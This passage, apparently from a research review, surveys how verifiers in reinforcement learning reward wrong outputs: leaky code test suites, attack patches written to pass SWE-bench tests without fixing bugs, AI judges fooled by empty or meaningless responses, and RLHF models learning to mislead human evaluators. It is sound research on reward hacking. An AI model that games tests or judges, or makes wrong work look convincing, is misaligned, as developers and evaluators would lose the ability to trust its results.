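A large test suite can still pass a wrong program if its inputs don't trigger the mistakes that a policy tends to make. The function is wrong on 3 years in every 400, so a hundred test years drawn at random would miss the mistake 47% of the time, while a single test for 1900 always catches it.

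These errors are systematic, because neither the program nor the tests change between attempts. Suppose the policy writes `year % 4 == 0` in 100 rollouts. A verifier that accepted 5% of wrong outputs at random would reward about 5 of them, but the test suite rewards all 100. If the policy instead writes a function that always returns false, the random verifier still rewards about 5 in 100 and the test suite rewards none. (The verdict can vary for programs that use random numbers or run close to the time limit.)

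Additional tests can be wrong, because test writers often get the expected answers by running a reference solution. If the reference also used `year % 4 == 0`, the expected answer for 1900 would be true, and the new test would reject correct programs.

### Training on a real suite with real gaps

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preprint from July 2026, tested how such errors affect training when they are not introduced deliberately. The experiment was preregistered, meaning its author set the main questions, number of runs and decision rules before collecting data. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 generated tests per exercise.

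The experiment used GRPO to train two copies of the same model on the same 250 tasks. One copy got its rewards from the original tests and the other from the added tests alone, with all other settings equal. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds and groups of eight rollouts. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and the author repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model of 1.3 billion and a Llama model of 1 billion. All the trained models were also scored with the added tests on 292 tasks they had not been trained on.

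The study counts a rewarded rollout as a false positive if it passes the original tests and fails the added ones. In the Qwen runs with the original tests, false positives made up 8.8% of all rollouts and about 15% of rewarded ones. Among groups with at least one rewarded rollout, the share in which every rewarded rollout was a false positive was 11.9% for Qwen, 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama.

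A few tasks produced most of the false positives, and a static audit of the untrained model identified them well. The rank correlation between a task's share of false positives in the audit and its share during training was 0.80 for Qwen. It was 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty, and the correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 training tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded Qwen rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Repairing the test suites of 18 tasks would remove about half of all false positives, although some of those suites have faults in the added tests rather than in the original ones.

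### How many of the programs were really wrong

A program that fails an added test may still be correct, so all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs were examined under written rules. Of these, 1,342 were verified as wrong, or 47.57% (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The shares for the DeepSeek and Llama models were 45.37% and 62.78%, but the Llama cases were examined least thoroughly. For Qwen, verified false positives therefore make up about 7% of rewarded rollouts, half the share suggested by the raw comparison of the two test suites.

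The remaining cases show how a large test suite can reject correct programs. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. Its reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 added tests have the wrong expected output, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". Another task specifies a whole number as input, but three of the added tests use decimals, which crash programs that rely on the specification. A third task is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance. The answer for an empty expression is never defined, but an added test accepts only one answer. In a fourth task, correct but slow programs run out of time on very large inputs.

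These judgements depend on rules that changed during the study. The share of verified errors fell from 68.84% under the first version to 59.91% and then 47.57%, as the author found more faults in the added tests. Each revision could only lower the figure, so the final number is more credible than the first, but another revision might have lowered it further.

### A higher reward and almost the same model

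During training, about 58.8% of the Qwen rollouts earned the reward under the original tests, compared with 50.4% under the added tests, a difference of 8.37 percentage points. False positives largely explain this difference. They made up 8.8 points of the 58.8%, and removing them leaves 50.0%, almost the same as the rate under the added tests.

On the 292 tasks not used in training, the Qwen model trained on the added tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the faulty suite. The prespecified test was whether training on the faulty suite lowered the score by less than 1.5 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop was 0.75 points. The bound was also below 1.5 points for the other two models.

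This is good evidence against a large loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that matters. Training improved both versions of the Qwen model by only about 2 points on these tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain. According to the study, five seeds are too few to reliably detect true gaps of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points.

The loss may also have been concentrated in particular kinds of task. On 47 tasks that the models had not trained on and whose original tests were known to be weak, the Qwen model trained on the added tests scored 1.60 points higher. But five of those tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the DeepSeek model showed a similar gap in the opposite direction. The paper presents this result as exploratory, and it is too unstable to support a conclusion either way.

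### Old mistakes or new ones

A policy can keep earning undeserved rewards without learning anything from them, if it continues to make the mistakes it made before training and the test suite continues to accept them. The study calls this selection. In learned exploitation, training makes the policy write accepted mistakes more often or find new ones. Only learned exploitation would be expected to grow with more training.

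The paper argues for selection, mainly because the false-positive share barely changed during training. It averaged 14.5% of rewarded Qwen rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

The base models already made the same mistakes before reinforcement learning. The study sampled new programs from the three base models on 11 tasks that kept producing false positives. On 9 of these tasks (7 or 10 with other ways of averaging), the trained policy's typical wrong output was at least as common among the base models' false positives as among the policy's. The policy also did not settle on one way of passing the tests. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs verified as wrong were different, and a search for known signs of deliberate cheating found none.

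GRPO gives all rewarded programs in a group the same advantage, which helps to explain why the policy did not move from correct programs to wrong ones. It also means that training did not favour correct programs over wrong ones that were rewarded. On the worst tasks, where every accepted program in the audit had been a false positive, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a program that passed both suites, compared with 98.8% on tasks that the audit found clean.

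The flat share is weaker evidence on those worst tasks because about 95% of the rewarded programs in mixed groups were already false positives. The share had almost no room to rise, even if the policy was writing wrong programs more often. The number of false positives per rollout is more informative in such cases. A follow-up experiment found a small increase in that number for Llama, about 0.16 percentage points per 100 steps by one estimate, but another estimate was compatible with no change. The study attributes the increase to early training, when the model was passing more tests in general.

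The follow-up mainly tested whether 400 steps had been too few. It trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps with three seeds each. The share of groups whose only rewards were false positives did not clearly grow in any run. The experiment would probably have detected growth of 0.43 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek, but for Llama it had a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise over the whole run.

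Even 800 steps gave the policies little opportunity to learn an exploit. The reported counts imply 16 rollouts per step, or two groups of eight, so each of the 250 tasks would have come up about three times in a 400-step run. A policy that writes a particular wrong program in one of those three groups gets very little reinforcement for it. Developers who train larger models for longer repeat the same tasks far more often, and a larger model may be better at finding what the tests don't check.

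A policy can also pick up habits that its tests don't check for. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to repair faulty programs, with passing the tests as the only reward. They then asked the models to fix programs that were already correct. The smallest model left 31% of these programs unchanged before training and 19% afterwards. The share fell from 37% to 31% for the middle model and from 31% to 27% for the largest. A needless edit is not a false positive if the program still works, and the trained models broke fewer correct programs than the untrained ones. But needless edits became more common during training even though no test directly rewarded them. The MBPP experiment looked for this kind of change in wrong programs and did not find it.

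The MBPP experiment has other limits. Its single author relied on language models for the code, the analysis and much of the writing, but made the final rulings on individual cases. All the training tasks are short exercises from one collection.

Because the two suites share no tests on most tasks, the added tests sometimes rewarded programs that failed the original ones. This happened in about 1.4% of their rewards, so the comparison model also received some false positives. For DeepSeek and Llama, the author rescored the tasks the models had not practised, requiring programs to pass both suites. This lowered the scores of both versions by similar amounts and left the main conclusion unchanged.

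### Patches for real software

Results on short exercises are weak evidence about the tasks that developers now use to train coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model receives the code of a real software project and a report of a problem, and must write a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily wrong patches pass such tests. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches for 49 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It succeeded on 9 tasks (18.4%) at the first attempt and on 14 (28.5%) after two further rounds in which it could learn from its failures. Gupta and Joshi cite these two percentages. On R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training, a single attempt succeeded on 4 of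 16 tasks (25%).

Later versions of the audit lowered the main figure. On 3 of the 14 tasks, the supposedly wrong patch had passed only because it contained the correct fix. This leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. Counting only patches that a human reader judged to be hacks lowers the figure to 16.3%. If the patch must also fail on an input that the problem report describes, the figure is 8.2%. Rajan could not check the R2E-Gym result in the same way because he had not stored the patches.

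The result also depends on the attacking model and what it can see, even when the test suites stay the same. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, hacked 28 of the 49 tasks (57%) in one run when it could see part of the correct fix, and about 32% when it could not.

Rajan also withdrew a second finding. The first version had reported that 134 publicly submitted models scored 14 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks than on others of similar difficulty, which suggested that they were benefiting from the weak tests. He later found that randomly chosen tasks produce a gap of that size 8% of the time. The hackable tasks also seem to be easier to solve correctly, which would explain much of the difference.

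An attack shows that a wrong patch can pass the tests, but the false-positive share depends on how often models submit such patches without being told to attack. The latest version of the audit counts these patches both with and without that instruction.

| Source of the tasks or patches | What Rajan counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | tasks with a successful attack | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
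| SWE-bench Pro V2 | tasks with a successful attack | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | tasks with a successful attack | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | tasks with a successful attack | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |
| SWE-smith training data | wrong patches among rewarded ones | 324 of 5,016 (6.5%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | wrong patches among rewarded ones | 9 of 384 (2.3%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1, five leading models | wrong patches among passing ones | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |

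The SWE-smith and Open-SWE-Traces figures come closest to measuring the share of false positives in training, because both datasets contain model-written patches that passed their tests. These figures are much lower than the attack figures for SWE-bench. Rajan describes them as lower bounds because his checks could miss errors. Language models also made every final judgement about whether a patch was wrong.

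Audits of passing programs are hard to compare until auditors agree on what counts as wrong, because the definition can change the result greatly. Of the 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on some requirement in the instructions. Two models agreed that 47 of those were wrong (3.5% of all passing patches), and a stricter review confirmed 12 (0.9%). Rajan also cites TestJack, a tool that rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, although it used different models and a different rule.

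OpenAI announced in February 2026 that 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited had flawed tests. It had selected tasks that models often failed, and the flaws it reported caused the tests to reject correct solutions, which is the opposite error. The percentage is therefore not a second estimate of false positives to compare with Rajan's.

### Adding tests without losing correct programs

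Adding tests can make the wrong programs fail, but each new test may also reject some correct programs, so repairing a test suite requires examples of both. Suppose a task has 100 programs known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong. The original tests accept all the correct programs and 20 of the wrong ones, and there are three candidate tests to add.

| Tests added | Wrong programs still accepted | Correct programs rejected |
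|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 16 |

A developer can limit the share of correct programs that the tests may wrongly reject, then choose the tests that catch the most wrong programs within that limit. With a limit of 2%, the developer would add tests A and B but not C. This lowers the false-positive rate from 20% to 3% and rejects one correct program. Adding test C would catch the last three wrong programs but reject 15 more correct ones. If those 15 all used the same valid method, such as one that is slow on large inputs, training would steer the policy away from that method altogether.

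Programming competitions are a convenient source of such examples because thousands of people have submitted correct and incorrect solutions. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, used these solutions to rebuild the tests for a large collection of competition problems. They wanted to reward programs for speed, and weak tests would let a fast but incorrect program earn that reward.

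The researchers first ran the human solutions again on the original tests, to confirm which were correct and find wrong ones that passed. A language model then wrote ten input generators for each problem, and each generator supplied 15 candidate tests. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its answer. This avoids relying on a single reference solution, which caused the 48 bad tests in the MBPP+ example, but it can still fail if many people make the same mistake.

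It was often unclear whether a new failure meant an invalid test, a mislabeled solution or an unsuitable problem, so Chambon and colleagues filtered all three. They removed tests that caused too many crashes or timeouts, and problems that had few correct solutions or a high false-positive rate. This made the tests more reliable but left only 2,723 of the 12,275 problems, with 430,215 new tests for correctness.

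Real software projects rarely have hundreds of solutions to the same task, so a repair of the tests usually starts from one reference patch. In Rajan's first attempt, a language model wrote new tests to block the attacks he had found. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch. One of them checked that a function decodes HTML, although the function is meant to encode it. Another language model, used as a judge, had approved many of these faulty tests without running them. It reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but Rajan could confirm only one when he ran the tests.

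His later procedure runs each new test to confirm that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. He found such a test for 290 of the 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. The procedure is simple and takes little compute, but the reference is the only correct patch that the new test is sure to accept. The test can still reject a different patch that solves the problem equally well.

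That error is common in existing training tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of problems from real projects. Two families of language models looked for correct patches that the tests reject, and had to back each finding with a patch that the auditors could run. They reported such a patch for 1,091 tasks, or 48%, and both families agreed on 963 of them.

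Most of the repairs in the SWE-Gym audit changed the problem description rather than the tests. If a test checks for something the description doesn't mention, such as a particular error message, the repair adds that requirement to the description. This gives a model a fair chance to pass without making the tests more lenient towards wrong patches. The added text must not give away the solution, and the repaired task must pass the whole audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met these conditions.

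## Wrong answers accepted by answer-checkers, AI judges and people

Many tasks have no tests to run, so the verifier compares the response with a reference answer or judges it directly. Suppose the reference answer is 3/8 and a rollout's long solution ends in 5/8. A rule-based checker looks only at the final answer, so it rejects 5/8 however convincing the solution is. A language model used as a judge usually receives the question, the reference and the response as one text, and any part of that text can influence its verdict. A person with a few minutes and no reference answer checks the steps that look doubtful, and may approve 5/8 if no step looks doubtful.

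A rule-based checker accepts a wrong answer only if its rule has a fault, such as a loose tolerance, or tests too little. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that tested too little. In their puzzles, a model had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the model labelled the cases correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding the rule, and one did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

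### Error rates on fixed sets of answers

In mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four training collections. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after confirming that these closely matched human verdicts. When three popular checkers graded answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, about 1% or less of the answers they accepted were wrong. Nearly all the checkers' mistakes were rejections of correct answers written in an unexpected form.

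AI judges cope better with varied answers, but published scores often don't show how many wrong answers the judges accept. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, as labelled by people. It reports accuracy rather than false-positive rates, but because half the responses are wrong, the false-positive rate can be at most twice the error rate. For gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate judge tested, the upper limits are 1.6% on multiple-choice questions, 4% on numbers, 10% on algebraic expressions and 17% on free text. The true rates are probably lower, because some of the errors were rejections of correct answers in an unfamiliar order or form.

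Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had disagreed. People found 709 of them wrong, a skew that the paper attributes to larger models' tendency to accept incorrect answers. On this set, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 87.9%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than most developers would use as a judge, scored 70.6%, slightly less than the 70.9% a verifier would score by rejecting every response.

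Direct measurements of both kinds of error differ widely by domain. Gupta and Joshi collect these:

| Domain | Verifier | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% |
| Competition mathematics | language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Medicine | weak judge with a rubric | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Science | weak judge with a rubric | 19.8% | 4.4% |

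A rubric is a list of criteria that a good response should meet, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. The rows are only roughly comparable because the figures come from different studies and the review doesn't give the denominator for each. The reference standard for the medicine and science figures was a panel of stronger models, which can also be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of rubric judges, cautions that agreement with a stronger judge does not establish correctness. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges make such similar mistakes that they carry about as much information as two independent ones.

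### The same judges as a source of reward

Huang and colleagues then used several of these verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rule-based checker graded every answer first, and a judge regraded only the answers that the checker had rejected. This keeps the checker's reliable acceptances and lets the judge recover correct answers that the rules missed, but any wrong answer the judge accepts becomes a new false positive.

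One judge was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The second was a copy that the researchers fine-tuned on about 20,000 of the original model's verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four collections, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recovered from 49% to 62% and lowered its false-positive share from 32% to 27%. A third judge, general-verifier, was more accurate than both. The table shows each judge's false-positive share on the answers that the rules had rejected, alongside the scores of the policy trained with that judge. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, and the science score is from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

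| Judge added to the rules | False-positive share | Trained on DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none added | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 27% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 10% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Policy before training | | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |

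The fine-tuned judge did better than the original judge on fixed answers but worse as a training reward. On DeepScaleR, its reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward from GPT-4o, used as the oracle, fell steeply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The 55.6 in the table does not reflect this collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint. On science questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy ended with a slightly lower score than it had before training.

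### Outputs that a fixed sample does not contain

A judge's accuracy on a fixed sample is an average over answers that existing models wrote. An error too rare to affect that average can still come to dominate during training, because training repeatedly samples from a policy and reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Suppose one output in 10,000 has an odd property that makes the judge wrongly accept it. A test set of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing no such output. Huang and colleagues' runs generated 8,192 rollouts per step, or about 3.7 million in 450 steps. About 370 of those would have the property even if training never made it more common, and each one rewarded on a hard problem would get a large positive advantage.

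Fine-tuning did little to protect the judge against such outputs, because the training examples were genuine attempts by a 32-billion-parameter model. On DeepScaleR, the only measured improvement was in recovering correct answers. Of the answers the judge accepted, 30% were wrong before fine-tuning and 31% after.

The researchers also tested the judges directly, using 471 problems and 13 kinds of response designed to deceive. The fine-tuned judge accepted responses with deceptive opening text more often than the original did (35% against 22%), and also accepted empty symbols more often (30% against 24%), but it accepted meaningless text less often (11% against 21%).

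It is unclear why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge, since the original judge also accepted more than a fifth of the responses in each of these three categories. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to find the original's weaknesses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy found weaknesses in the fine-tuned judge. Chance may have played a part. The prompts may have too, since the fine-tuned judge received the question along with the two answers and the original received only the answers.

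*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges accept responses with no content. There is some evidence that including the question in the judge's prompt makes this more likely. When the question was removed, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted such responses fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer. But general-verifier was also given the question and trained policies well, so including it does not by itself cause a collapse.

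The table gives judges' false-positive rates on responses with no content, averaged over ten such responses in each domain.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | General reasoning | School arithmetic | MATH | AIME | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
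| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models, but the comparison with ordinary accuracy should remain useful for longer. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, scoring 0.88 to GPT-4o's 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet it was more than four times as likely as GPT-4o to accept a response with no content. A developer who compared only the two models' agreement with people would not have seen this difference.

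Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge on 160,000 ordinary training examples and 20,000 truncated responses labelled as wrong. Its agreement with people stayed at 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers. But they tested it only on fixed data, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Another group hardened its judges in a similar way, then searched for new weaknesses and found inputs that still produced false-positive rates of 9% to 31%.

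Policies have also exploited weaknesses in judges outside mathematics. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tasks for software agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its messages with material so complex that the judge wrongly approved them. Adding a check on the style of the messages stopped this in later runs. In medicine, Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which a weak judge credited more and more rubric criteria. The share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% at first to 65% later. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

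Accuracy on fixed data is still useful for ruling out bad judges. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with verifiers whose accuracy on their benchmark ranged from 61% to 95%. Verifiers that scored 81% or less made the policy worse, and those that scored 92% or more improved it. In programming, too, a policy did better with a 30-billion-parameter judge than with a 4-billion-parameter one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly reports that a strong judge matters most when the answers are hard to verify, such as complex mathematical expressions. These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned judge was only slightly more accurate than the original. Judges that are much more accurate seem to train better policies, but a small difference in accuracy can matter less than a weakness that the test set didn't reveal.

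Whether a judge writes out its reasoning may also matter. Huang and colleagues trained another policy with xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without any written reasoning. In their attack tests, it accepted about 1% or less of most kinds of deceptive response. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's, and there was no late collapse. They suggest that misleading responses have more opportunity to influence a judge that reasons in writing. This result comes from one run of about 550 steps, and a longer run or a stronger policy might still expose a weakness.

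### Human evaluators

People can also become worse at spotting wrong answers when a model has learned to produce convincing ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate two 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a reward model to imitate human judgements and then uses it to train the policy. One of the two models answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

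The training reward came from reward models or program tests, not from the people in the study. For question answering, one run used a reward model trained on human verdicts about this task, and another used a reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because the evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

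The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer and programmers had ten, and none of them knew whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts. The correct verdicts were established by people without time limits and, for programs, by a full test suite.

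| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs. Approval rose largely because people accepted more wrong outputs. If a model is wrong 60% of the time, an 18-point rise in the evaluators' false-positive rate adds about 11 points to its approval rate, even if it gives no more correct answers. The researchers calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

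The evaluators remained careful. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them. The trained model's wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one.

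For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the correct reward. True accuracy improved, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

The size of the effect probably depends on the conditions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes, and the readers' verdicts were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. Experts with more time might have caught more of the errors. Even so, an auditor who relied on the programmers' false-positive rate from before training would have underestimated the rate after training by 18 points.

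Later work found a similar effect when language models replaced people as judges. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies learned to exploit judges of every size that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Judges that did reason were harder to exploit directly, but the policy's outputs also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as their standard. On a creative-writing benchmark, those outputs won 89.6% of their comparisons.

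## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning or misread images

A verifier can compare final answers perfectly and still reward bad work, because many solutions end in the same answer. Suppose the task is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, the answer key has 1/4, and four rollouts give that answer.

| Reasoning in the rollout | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 1 |
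| Takes 16 as 2³ and 64 as 2⁵, then subtracts the exponents | 1/4 | 1 |
| Guesses that the answer is a simple fraction | 1/4 | 1 |

Only the top rollout is sound. Crossing out a shared digit is not a valid rule, and apart from trivial cases it works for only three other pairs of two-digit numbers (19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). In the third rollout both exponents are one too low, so the errors cancel in the subtraction. GRPO gives all four the same advantage.

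Answer-checking still discourages bad reasoning to some extent. Striking out the sixes turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong, so a policy that relies on this trick will lose rewards on other questions. How much flawed positives matter therefore depends on how often bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer, and on whether training moves the policy towards better reasoning anyway.

### How common flawed positives are

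Ding and colleagues made the fullest measurements. They had three models, with 1.7, 7 and 70 billion parameters, answer mathematics questions from the DAPO-Math dataset before any further reinforcement learning. They then used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the responses that reached the correct answer, and it found invalid steps in between 20% and 40% of them.

Ding and colleagues use a strict definition, under which one invalid step makes a solution flawed even if the model later notices and corrects it. They partly accept this consequence, suggesting that a long rollout that depends heavily on self-correction could also count as flawed. Counting only solutions that never recover from their errors would give a lower figure.

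Flawed positives were most common on problems that a model rarely solved, and much less common on those it usually solved. However, when Ding and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on DAPO-Math, the flawed share of correct rollouts stayed at about 30% even as accuracy rose steadily, so sound and flawed solutions both became more common.

Ding and colleagues see the flat share as a sign that training struggles to move models from unreliable reasoning to real problem-solving. If sound and flawed rollouts received equal advantages, that would help explain the flat share, as it did in the experiment on short Python exercises, where the share of false positives also stayed flat.

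### Detecting and penalising them

The obvious remedy is to reward flawed positives less, which requires a detector fast enough to grade every correct rollout during training. Ding and colleagues considered Qwen3-32B too slow for this. Smaller models were fast enough but flagged too many sound solutions. On a test set of solutions with correct answers, a 4-billion-parameter model caught 97.9% of the flawed ones, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. A 72-billion-parameter critic built for checking mathematical steps did little better, catching 91.0% of the flawed solutions, with 74.3% of its flags correct.

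They therefore trained the 4-billion-parameter model as a detector, using reinforcement learning. A detector that only has to say "flawed" or "sound" can be right by guessing, which would make its own training full of flawed positives. So the reward also depends on where the detector locates the first error. It gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and if it correctly calls a solution flawed, it loses

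$$\frac{|\hat t - t^*|}{n},$$

where $\hat t$ is the step it names, $t^*$ is the labelled step and $n$ is the number of steps. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and the detector names step 7, the reward is 0.7 instead of 1.

After training, the detector caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. Both figures are slightly higher than those of Qwen3-32B, which had labelled the training data. To reduce labelling errors, Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B three times on each solution and kept only those where all three runs found the same first error or all found none. This removes random mistakes, but if the model consistently marks something harmless as an error, all three runs can agree.

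The training method, FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), then gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive $1 - \lambda$. The penalty $\lambda$ is 1 by default, so a flawed positive earns 0. The rest of the group determines whether the policy learns to produce or avoid flawed positives, as these groups of eight show.

| Group of eight | Reward | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
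|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | answer only | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| | with penalty | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 sound, 2 flawed, 3 wrong | answer only | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| | with penalty | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | answer only | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| | with penalty | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

With the default penalty, the advantage of a flawed positive turns negative when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. More generally, for a penalty $\lambda$, it turns negative when the ratio of sound solutions to wrong answers exceeds $2/\lambda - 1$. The number of flawed positives does not affect this threshold. Ding and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a warm-up stage to a refinement stage of training, but the calculation applies to each group separately. On easy problems the policy learns to avoid flawed positives from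 the start, and on very hard ones it may keep learning from them until training ends.

They also argue that the penalty makes updates more cautious once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, because it increases the standard deviation. This is only partly right. In the last group above, the penalty increases the standard deviation but also lowers the mean reward, so the advantage of a sound solution nearly doubles.

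Ding and colleagues compared FAPO with answer-only training on a 32-billion-parameter model. The flawed shares in the table are Qwen3-32B's judgements.

| Test | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, answer only | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

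Accuracy also rose on two other mathematics tests and a programming test, and the average over all six tests went from 51.0% to 54.8%. The detector added less than 20% to the training time.

The gains in accuracy are better evidence for FAPO than the fall in flawed reasoning, because Qwen3-32B both measured that fall and labelled the detector's training data. The flawed share would have fallen even if FAPO had merely taught the policy to avoid reasoning that Qwen3-32B flags as flawed. People checked 20 correct answers per test from each model and found 15 flawed out of 60 with answer-only training and 9 out of 60 with FAPO, a difference that could easily be chance. Both the people and Qwen3-32B found far more flawed positives on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions are multiple-choice and a guess is often enough.

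More detailed rewards for reasoning can create new weaknesses. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The policy learned to write only the steps in which it had very high confidence. Scores rose early and then stalled, and the solutions had more gaps than before.

### Stepping stones or traps

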